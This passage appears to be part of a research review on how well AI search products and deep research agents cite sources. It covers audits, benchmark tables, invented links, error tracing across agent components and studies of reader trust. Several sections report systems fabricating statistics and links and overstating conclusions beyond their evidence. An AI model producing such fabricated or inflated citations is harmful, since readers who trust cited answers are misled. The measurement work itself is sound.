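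Audits also differ in how they treat uncited statements, which adds to the confusion. Agnoli and colleagues exclude them from the 47.1% support rate, which would fall to 33% if every uncited factual statement counted as unsupported. Xu and colleagues check every extracted claim against the cited pages, whether or not the claim has a citation next to it.

Each team also handles unreadable pages differently. In Xu and colleagues' study, a missing page can make a supported claim look unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues set a statement aside if none of its readable pages support it and another page is unreadable. Their uncorrected rate of support could be from 39% to 56%, depending on what the unreadable pages contained. Seo and colleagues drop any citation whose page is unreadable. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds, which is plausible for suitability because many of the missing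 pages were forums and blogs. For fidelity, nobody knows whether the missing 37% of citations were better or worse than the rest.

These differences make it unsafe to rank products across audits or to treat the change from 48.5% in 2023 to 11.0% in 2026 as a trend. Comparing products within one audit is safer, as long as the researchers extract every product's text in the same way.

### What an outside audit cannot determine

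An outside auditor sees the question, the answer and the cited pages, but not what happened in between. Suppose that an auditor finds the leave assistant's claim about six weeks' notice and no passage that supports it. At least four faults could have produced the same answer:

- The search missed a document that contains the rule.
- The search found it, but the relevance grader discarded it.
- The model used the document but failed to cite it.
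- The model made the rule up.

Each fault needs a different fix. A looser threshold would help only with the second fault, and a stricter verifier would remove the claim in all four cases, even when the rule is real.

For the same reason, none of these audits can show whether a relevance grader was present or whether it helped. Google says a custom Gemini model produces its overviews alongside its ranking systems, but that description doesn't explain how the system accepts or rejects individual passages. Perplexity's reasoning model could have done better because of stricter passage selection, more careful writing, or a habit of citing only when the support is obvious. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these stages while the companies keep their retrieval systems closed. Models from one company may share a grader, a citation format and training methods as well as a search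 index, so their similar scores don't show that the search index is the cause.

Reliance is equally hard to observe. Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations for why support was not linked to medical accuracy. The web pages may be outdated or wrong, the model may answer mainly from memory, or it may write the answer first and then look for matching citations. They propose comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval, which would help separate these explanations but requires more control than a public search page gives.

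Xu and colleagues ask Google for interfaces designed for auditors. An interface that only delivered answers and citations faster would allow larger samples but would not show the cause of each failure. To find it, auditors would also need the passages the search returned, the grader's decision on each passage, and the draft answer before any correction.

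## Tests of deep research agents

A deep research agent searches many times, so it handles far more text than a search product that writes one short answer. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's agent the same question ten times, and the median report had 5,292 words and cited 79 different pages.

Many agents divide this work between components. One searches and extracts text, another writes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report from the notes, so the final text can be a summary of summaries. Suppose an agent compares parental leave across the fictional company's offices. Its first note reads "Ireland: 20 weeks at full pay from January 2026 [Irish handbook]. Spain: 24 weeks [Spanish handbook]." A later step shortens this to "Since January 2026, the offices have offered 20 to 24 weeks at full pay [Irish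 handbook]." The Spanish rule has no start date and provides only for "paid" leave, so the new sentence overstates it, and also drops the Spanish citation. A report that copies this sentence will match the notes but misstate the Spanish policy.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, name three ways this kind of synthesis fails. The agent may overlook contradictions between sources, fill gaps with unsupported content, or drift from the question.

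### Working links, unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues compared 14 models on research questions from a pool of 130. Each model ran in an agent that searched the web and wrote a report. Software paired the sentences with their citations and downloaded the cited pages. Three yes-or-no tests then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. A language model judged topic and support.

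| Model | Link works | On topic | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
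| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the cited page supported the claim in 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. A reader who clicks a citation will usually find a relevant page, but it may not contain the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below the older Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below the older GPT-5.2. All 14 models date from May 2026 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

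The samples were probably smaller than the full pool of 130 questions. Each model's success rate is the share of questions for which it produced a report with valid citations. Rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 questions but possible with 30. If the sample was 30 questions, Pixtral Large's support score comes from five reports.

The scoring is also strict. A citation fails if the judge is uncertain, and each citation has to support the claim on its own. In the earlier comparison of Irish and Spanish leave, both citations would fail because the claim needs both handbooks. When a citation follows several uncited sentences, the software applies it to all of them. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark from November, is more lenient. Its judge may combine sources, has a separate label for partial support, and must not treat a page it couldn't obtain as a contradiction.

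Onweller and colleagues calibrated the support judge by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts, but they don't report its recall or specificity, so readers can't correct the rates for the judge's errors. The topic judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the support judge, but if it had one, evidence further down a long page would have counted as missing.

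*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% across systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions. On the DRACO benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, so their much lower figures are probably due more to the agents and the scoring rules than to harder questions.

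### Does more searching weaken the citations?

To test the effect of search depth, Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, which are requests to search or to open a page. These are the shares of citations that supported their claims:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
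| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was about 42 percentage points, though the paper gives it as a percentage. GPT-5.4 lost 61.9 points, or 79% of its initial score, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22.1 points, or 28%. Links kept working and pages stayed on topic at every depth.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. This is plausible, because long inputs can lower accuracy even without distracting content. However, an agent that searches more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, or attach more citations to each sentence, and the strict scoring would penalize both. The number of citations behind each score is unknown. At 2 calls it could be very small, since 4 of 5 citations would give 80.0% and 11 of 14 would give 78.6%. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and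 10 calls, so the size of the fall depends heavily on the score at 2 calls.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. *MagTrace* (2026) tested an agent that looks up the magnetic order of materials, and scored whether its cited papers exist, are eligible and support the claim. The score was 0.425 without search, 0.812 with a single search and 0.867 for the full agent. More searching didn't harm the citations here, though looking up one property is easier than writing a broad report. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that systems that cited more documents tended to overstate their evidence more. Within any one system, though, the number of documents cited had almost no correlation with overstatement (0.03).

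### How much of each source the agent reads

An agent can open many sources and read little of each. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, July 2026) separated the effect of reading more from the effect of finding better sources. The study used one small model, Qwen3-4B, on a laptop. For each of 63 tasks, the agent wrote a cited brief on the research question of a real paper, and the papers in that paper's reference list counted as the right sources. All of them were in a fixed collection of 1,062 documents, so if the agent missed one, its search or selection had failed.

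Chaganti gave the model either the right papers or ordinary search results, and showed it between 400 and 1,500 characters of each.

| Sources | Characters shown | Cited claims with support | Right papers cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right papers | 400 | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Right papers | 1,500 | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Search results | 400 | 44.6% | 40.3% |
| Search results | 1,500 | 58.1% | 39.6% |

Showing the model more text raised support for its claims by 21 points when it was given the right papers and by 14 points when it was given search results. At 1,500 characters, it supported its claims equally well in both cases. With search results, however, the share of the right papers it cited stayed near 40%, because the search found only 43% of them. The model cited more than 90% of the right papers that the search found.

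Chaganti's combined score, which is support multiplied by the share of right papers cited, rose from 0.18 to 0.22 with search results. Chaganti calls this nearly flat, although it is a statistically significant gain of about a quarter. More important, retrieval limits the combined score to 0.40, even if every cited claim had support.

A separate test on shorter briefs compared three ways to repair weak claims after writing: deleting them, rewriting them, or moving their citations. Support rose from 44% to 66–69%, but the share of the right papers that the briefs cited fell from 39% to 27–30%. The repairs therefore made the briefs more reliable but narrower, and they could not add papers the search had missed.

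An entailment model judged whether the sources supported the claims, and a second automatic judge also found that more text helped, but no person checked either judge on these briefs. Longer excerpts also include text beyond the abstract, so the benefit may come from which part of a paper the model is given. In every run, more than half the sentences had no citation.

Commercial agents also cite many pages they have not opened. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and relied mainly on search snippets for the rest. The snippets had a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 fetched only 2% of its cited pages in full.

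They studied a failure that checking citations one at a time can miss, in which a conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. One report concluded that three techniques together would keep very large models fast, although its sources had not tested them in combination. To detect such claims, one program collects supporting evidence from all the cited documents and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts the claim. A judge then rates the claim from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. On the largest of four benchmarks, these shares of claims scored 3 or more:

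| System | Overstated claims |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% |
| QUEST | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is recent; *AlienBench* (2026) lists a version dated 21 September 2026. Shao and colleagues trained the agent DR Tulu partly with a reward for supported citations. DR Tulu still overstated its conclusions, perhaps because a conclusion can go too far even when each citation supports its part of it.

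The rates are rough. In a human check, one annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored that high.

The share of overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 when the agents received both the full text of the documents they had cited and instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. For Luna, the full text alone reduced the share to 23%, and the instructions alone reduced it to 26%.

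### Which component makes the mistake

A score for the finished report does not show where an error began. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues examined the components of three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They compared sampled sentences from each component with that component's inputs and sorted the mistakes into four types.

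| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence. | TrajectoryKit attaches an invented statistic to a real source. |
| Reliance on uncited input | The support comes from a note without a citation. | AI-Q repeats an uncited note about how to interpret a financial model. |
| Uncited output | The input had a citation, but the output has none. | AI-Q paraphrases Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and drops the reference. |
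| Insufficient citations | The output cites only some of the sources it needs. | A press release supports PwC's $1 billion investment in AI, but not the added claim that this is 0.5% of its annual fee income. |

A language model applied these definitions. On 50 sentences it chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time (κ = 0.62). The main test used 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench, with these shares of faulty sentences or extracts:

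| Component's output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft report | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents were most reliable when they worked on a single page. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarize one page at a time, while AI-Q's summaries combine all the results of a search, which probably explains much of their higher error rate.

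Citations fully supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent did badly despite its accurate orchestrator, partly because some of its citations pointed to internal notes instead of web pages.

Hirsch and colleagues then traced each faulty sentence back through the system. The orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator's share is probably too high, because the tracing starts with the finished report and stops at the first component that made a mistake. If the orchestrator drops a citation from a claim that the researcher invented, the error counts only against the orchestrator. Using a note that the researcher left uncited also counts against the orchestrator.

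The mix of errors differed between systems. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 11% in MS-Agent's, and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit uses the small gpt-oss-20b throughout, while the other two systems use a stronger model for the orchestrator than for the components that search and take notes. Model strength could plausibly explain the difference, but nobody has yet tested this by swapping models within one system.

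These results are a reason to check the finished report against the original pages, because checking it against the notes would miss any error already in the notes. Many of the failures in systems like AI-Q are missing or incomplete citations, which a verifier could fix by attaching the right source, but in systems like TrajectoryKit there is often no right source, so the verifier would have to delete much of the report.

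Another check belongs at the point where the system first combines several documents. In one AI-Q run, the search component fabricated a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator both passed it on unchanged. Catching the claim there would have kept it out of all later text. Keeping the original extracts with the notes would make both checks easier.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Replacing the research notes with extracts from the cited pages raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, and telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the first change and 91.0% with the second, and overall report quality barely changed. The standard errors on recall are 3 to 4 points, so the 5-point gains could be partly chance.

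### Invented links and how to remove them

In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published a test of whether the links cited by ten models and agents on DeepResearch Bench worked. They counted a link as invalid if it returned an error or failed to connect, apart from errors that usually mean a site is blocking automated visitors. They then looked for each invalid link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the link as stale, because the page had once existed. Otherwise they classed it as invented.

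Across the ten systems, 5–18% of links were invalid and 3–13% were invented. Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3%. Rao and colleagues report that research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. The 10.7% average covers only two agents, and Google's produced almost three quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than most of the ordinary search models had. For four of OpenAI's search models, every invalid link was invented, which suggests they sometimes wrote addresses from memory. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

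The archive test can mistake a real page for an invented one if the page disappeared before the archive copied it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which uses a similar test, therefore treats a missing record as a sign that a link is probably invented, not as proof.

Rao and colleagues also built a correction tool, urlhealth, which runs the same kind of check while a model is answering. The model submits its links, learns which are dead or probably invented, and can replace them before giving its final answer. On 435 expert-written questions, the share of invalid links fell as follows:

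| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of the links the models proposed. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the rates were similar in final answers, another 1–2% of their links would be dead. The model also has to act on the results. In an early trial, GPT-5 nano kept proposing links the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still invalid.

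An operator can use a simpler safeguard by logging every page the system retrieves and discarding links the system never fetched, as Hirsch and colleagues did. Neither method tests whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. When *MagTrace*'s model worked without search, 17% of the abstracts it cited contradicted its claims, although the papers were real.

### The same question, different sources

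Pykälä and Kaski ran their test on 27 April 2026 with a preview version of Google Deep Research and a single question about cybersecurity. They published the results in October. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of links that appear in both by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The median overlap in links was just over 0.01, which two reports with 79 links each would reach by sharing about two. The overlap was higher, at 0.12, for the people, organizations, products and other named things in the reports. A typical report mentioned 162 of these, so two such reports would share about 35. The reports agreed most on countries and known hacker groups, and hardly at all on security products and techniques.

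Many pages can support the same fact, so citations with low overlap can still be correct. The measure also counts two addresses for the same document as different sources. The variation could come from the search, from the choice of what to cite, or from both. Testing one agent on one question can't show how common the variation is.

Variation between runs makes reports harder to check. Someone who repeats a question to confirm a report will probably get a different set of sources. An audit of one report per question misses this variation, and a report that passes a citation check gives little assurance that the next one will.

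## Studies of how readers use citations

Citations can reduce harm by letting readers check sources and discover errors, or because having to cite sources makes the system's answers more accurate. Tests by Yeginbergen and colleagues gave mixed evidence of greater accuracy, so much depends on what readers do. If they seldom open sources but trust an answer more because it has them, citations could make wrong answers more harmful.

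### How often people open cited sources

A Google results page with an AI Overview links to other websites both in the overview's citations and in the ordinary results. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked clicks on both kinds of link by 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of the panel's 68,879 searches produced an overview.

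Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analyzed a randomized experiment that *The Washington Post* ran on its own search page in late 2024. Of 37,561 readers, 10,922 saw an AI answer citing up to five articles above the usual results, and the rest saw only the results. The table shows how often people's next step was to open each kind of link:

| Study | Ordinary result, no AI answer | Ordinary result, with AI answer | Cited source |
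|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues (Google) | 15% | 8% | 1% |
| Lee and colleagues (*The Washington Post*) | 52.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% |

People who search a newspaper's archive usually want to read an article, while many Google users only want a quick fact, which probably explains much of the gap. The newspaper's 14.3% is also a high estimate, because it includes any article that an AI answer had cited earlier in the session, even if the reader opened it from the ordinary results.

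The Google figure has errors in both directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, a July 2025 account of the same data, a click on a link that appeared in both the overview and the search results counted as a click on the overview. But the researchers could also have missed some clicks, because they matched clicks only to the first three cited sources and collected the results pages in April, by which time some overviews may have changed. Even if they missed as many clicks as they counted, the rate would be only 2%.

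Chatbot users don't check references much more often. In a user study described in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of any platform, about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking them. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even on systems with less accurate references.

People describe themselves as more careful than they appear in the click data. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least once a month, and 94.7% said they verify chatbot responses some of the time. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the most common methods. These findings are compatible with the click data, because someone who checks one answer in fifty still checks some of the time.

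In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 303 people. They found that 42% of the participants who received citations checked at least one by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations.

Readers may also check more often when an error would have serious consequences, which an average over all answers would not show. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% of people gave an important or high-stakes subject as a reason to double-check.

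### Fewer visits to other websites

Google mostly shows overviews for questions and longer searches, which might lead to fewer clicks even without an overview. Chapekis and colleagues still found fewer clicks after adjusting for the form of the search and for individual habits, but an experiment gives stronger evidence of cause.

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 US Chrome users, who installed an extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension hid every overview for 374 of them and moved the other results up. Another 396 used Google as normal. When Google produced an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't, so the overviews reduced these clicks by 38%. They also raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 72%. For searches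 that produced no overview, the groups behaved alike. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%.

They count as "organic" any unpaid click to an outside website from anywhere on the page, including the overview's citations, though the word usually refers to ordinary search results. The 38% is therefore the net loss after counting clicks on citations, and clicks on ordinary results must have fallen by at least as much. Their later article reports that citations in overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that means 8% of the outside clicks on pages with an overview, citations received about three clicks per hundred searches. That rate is higher than in the 2025 browsing data but still low.

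The loss occurred only when the overview was at the top of the page. In those searches, people made 0.32 outside clicks per search with the overview and 0.60 without it. When the overview was further down, the rates were 0.68 and 0.69. Google chooses the position, so differences between the searches may explain part of this contrast.

A third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode and made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches on normal Google. Many people in this group dropped out or found ways around the extension, so the comparison is only suggestive.

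Hiding the overviews made no difference to how people rated the quality of the information or how easy it was to find. Over 95% either noticed no change or weren't sure. However, Agarwal and Sen did not test whether people ended up with correct information. Readers who skip the websites lose little when the overview is correct, but they miss a chance to notice unsupported claims, which made up 11.0% of the claims that Xu and colleagues checked.

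### Why click rates can mislead

How often readers click on citations depends partly on the layout. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), participants wrote essays with the help of a chatbot that showed each of them about 26 citations. They clicked on citation markers an average of 4.0 times with a layout that hid the source text until they expanded it, and 0.8 to 1.2 times with three other layouts. The first group had to click to see the text, so their extra clicks don't show that they checked more carefully. They also put about as many citations in their essays as the others did. A reader who can see the quoted passage next to the answer may check it without clicking.

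Even a low rate can expose an error that many people see. If each reader has a 1% chance of opening the source, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n readers opens it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each reader independently has a 1% chance of opening a citation, the chance that at least one reader opens it is about 10% for 10 readers, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. A reader who opens it still has to notice that the source doesn't support the claim and report the error. Relying on readers in this way could work for an assistant that answers employees' questions about leave, because many employees ask the same question and the company can correct the answer for everyone. It offers little protection for a deep research report that only one person reads.

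### Trust in answers with bad citations

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of references in a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some saw the answers without references, some with valid linked references, and some with linked references that included broken or invented ones. Participants then rated their agreement with five statements, such as that the answer was accurate or complete, on a seven-point scale.

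References significantly increased both trust in the answer and willingness to share it. Invalid references increased both as much as valid ones did. However, the effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions: whether AI will replace jobs, whether civilian oversight of police affects crime, and what governments do about inflation. It was not significant for the questions about health care or vaccines, where a false answer could do direct harm.

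The experiment shows that readers' trust did not depend on the quality of the evidence. Readers who trusted an answer with broken links did not necessarily believe something false, because the answers did not depend on whether the links worked.

Ding and colleagues got a slightly different result. Their participants each asked ten questions of their own, received answers from GPT-4 with zero, one or five citations, and rated their trust from 1 to 10. The citations were either relevant search results or random links taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations did not increase trust more than one did. But they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

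That is puzzling, because the citations appeared as plain numbers, and participants had to move the mouse over them to see the web address, which they never did for about 90% of the answers. Perhaps some people found an irrelevant link and then distrusted later answers as well. If so, bad citations reduce trust only among people who check them.

The abstract also reports that even random citations raised trust. Answers whose random citations participants had checked averaged 7.55, not a significant difference from the 7.73 for answers without citations. This comparison leaves out the random citations that nobody checked, so it neither confirms nor refutes the abstract. The main tests also treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so they probably overstate how certain the results are.

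Participants rated answers lower when they had checked the citations. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that distrust leads people to check, but checking a disappointing source could also have lowered the rating.

In the largest experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot conversation each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a correct or an incorrect answer. The conversations included source icons, a confidence rating, both or neither. These additions slightly changed how people perceived the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. Readers outside an experiment seldom learn the right answer, however, so they are left with their first impression. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whether or not the icons or ratings were shown.

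### Tools that help readers find errors

Checking sources seems to help people judge when they can rely on an AI answer. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which it did, although some people still relied on wrong answers.

If readers rarely make the effort, a designer can reduce the effort required. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three kinds of help for people judging whether an AI-generated answer was correct:

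- the source document alone, as a PDF
- passages that BM25 selected from the document
- an explanation written by a language model

Both the passages and the explanations made people faster than the document alone. However, the explanations also made people rely more on the AI's answers, which made people worse at detecting wrong ones. The passages balanced speed and accuracy well for simple checks, but the study suggests that giving people the whole document may lead to more accurate judgements for complicated ones.

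Showing readers a source passage can be safer than showing them an explanation. Suppose the leave assistant answers that employees in Ireland get 24 weeks of paid parental leave. A reader who sees the sentence "Employees in Spain get 24 weeks of paid parental leave" can spot the mistake at once. An explanation that the company handbook provides for 24 weeks would hide it.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who tended to prefer quotations from the source to plain links because quotations show which part of the source the answer uses. One user also complained about links to fake or non-existent websites.

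A system could also display the verifier's verdict next to each sentence. The closest evidence comes from experiments that displayed the model's confidence. Li and Aral highlighted low-confidence text in orange and, in one version, high-confidence text in green. Both versions reduced trust, but the one with green did so less. They measured trust, not whether readers detected errors, so the result doesn't show that highlighting made readers more discerning. In another experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, highlighting uncertain text made people rely less on wrong answers but also made them reject more correct ones.

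Readers can misunderstand such labels too. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so it didn't need checking again. A label reading "supported" can easily lead to the same mistake, since a claim may be false even when its label is correct.

### A published report with AI errors

Professional review does not always catch these errors. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) described a report by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG as full of AI hallucinations. The 12 June article also included a warning from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, about the rise of invented citations.

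It is unknown whether a retrieval system was involved. If the model wrote from memory, the invented references were not the fault of a relevance grader or passage-level verifier, because neither would have been in use. If there was a retrieval system, someone could have found the invented references by checking them against a log of the pages it had fetched.

The case shows that a large firm can publish such errors. Publicized cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding them and reports with sound references don't make the news. The case also doesn't show whether the reviewers opened any of the references. One plausible explanation for why they missed the errors is that an invented reference looks the same on the page as a real one, so a reviewer who checks only that each claim has a reference will approve both.
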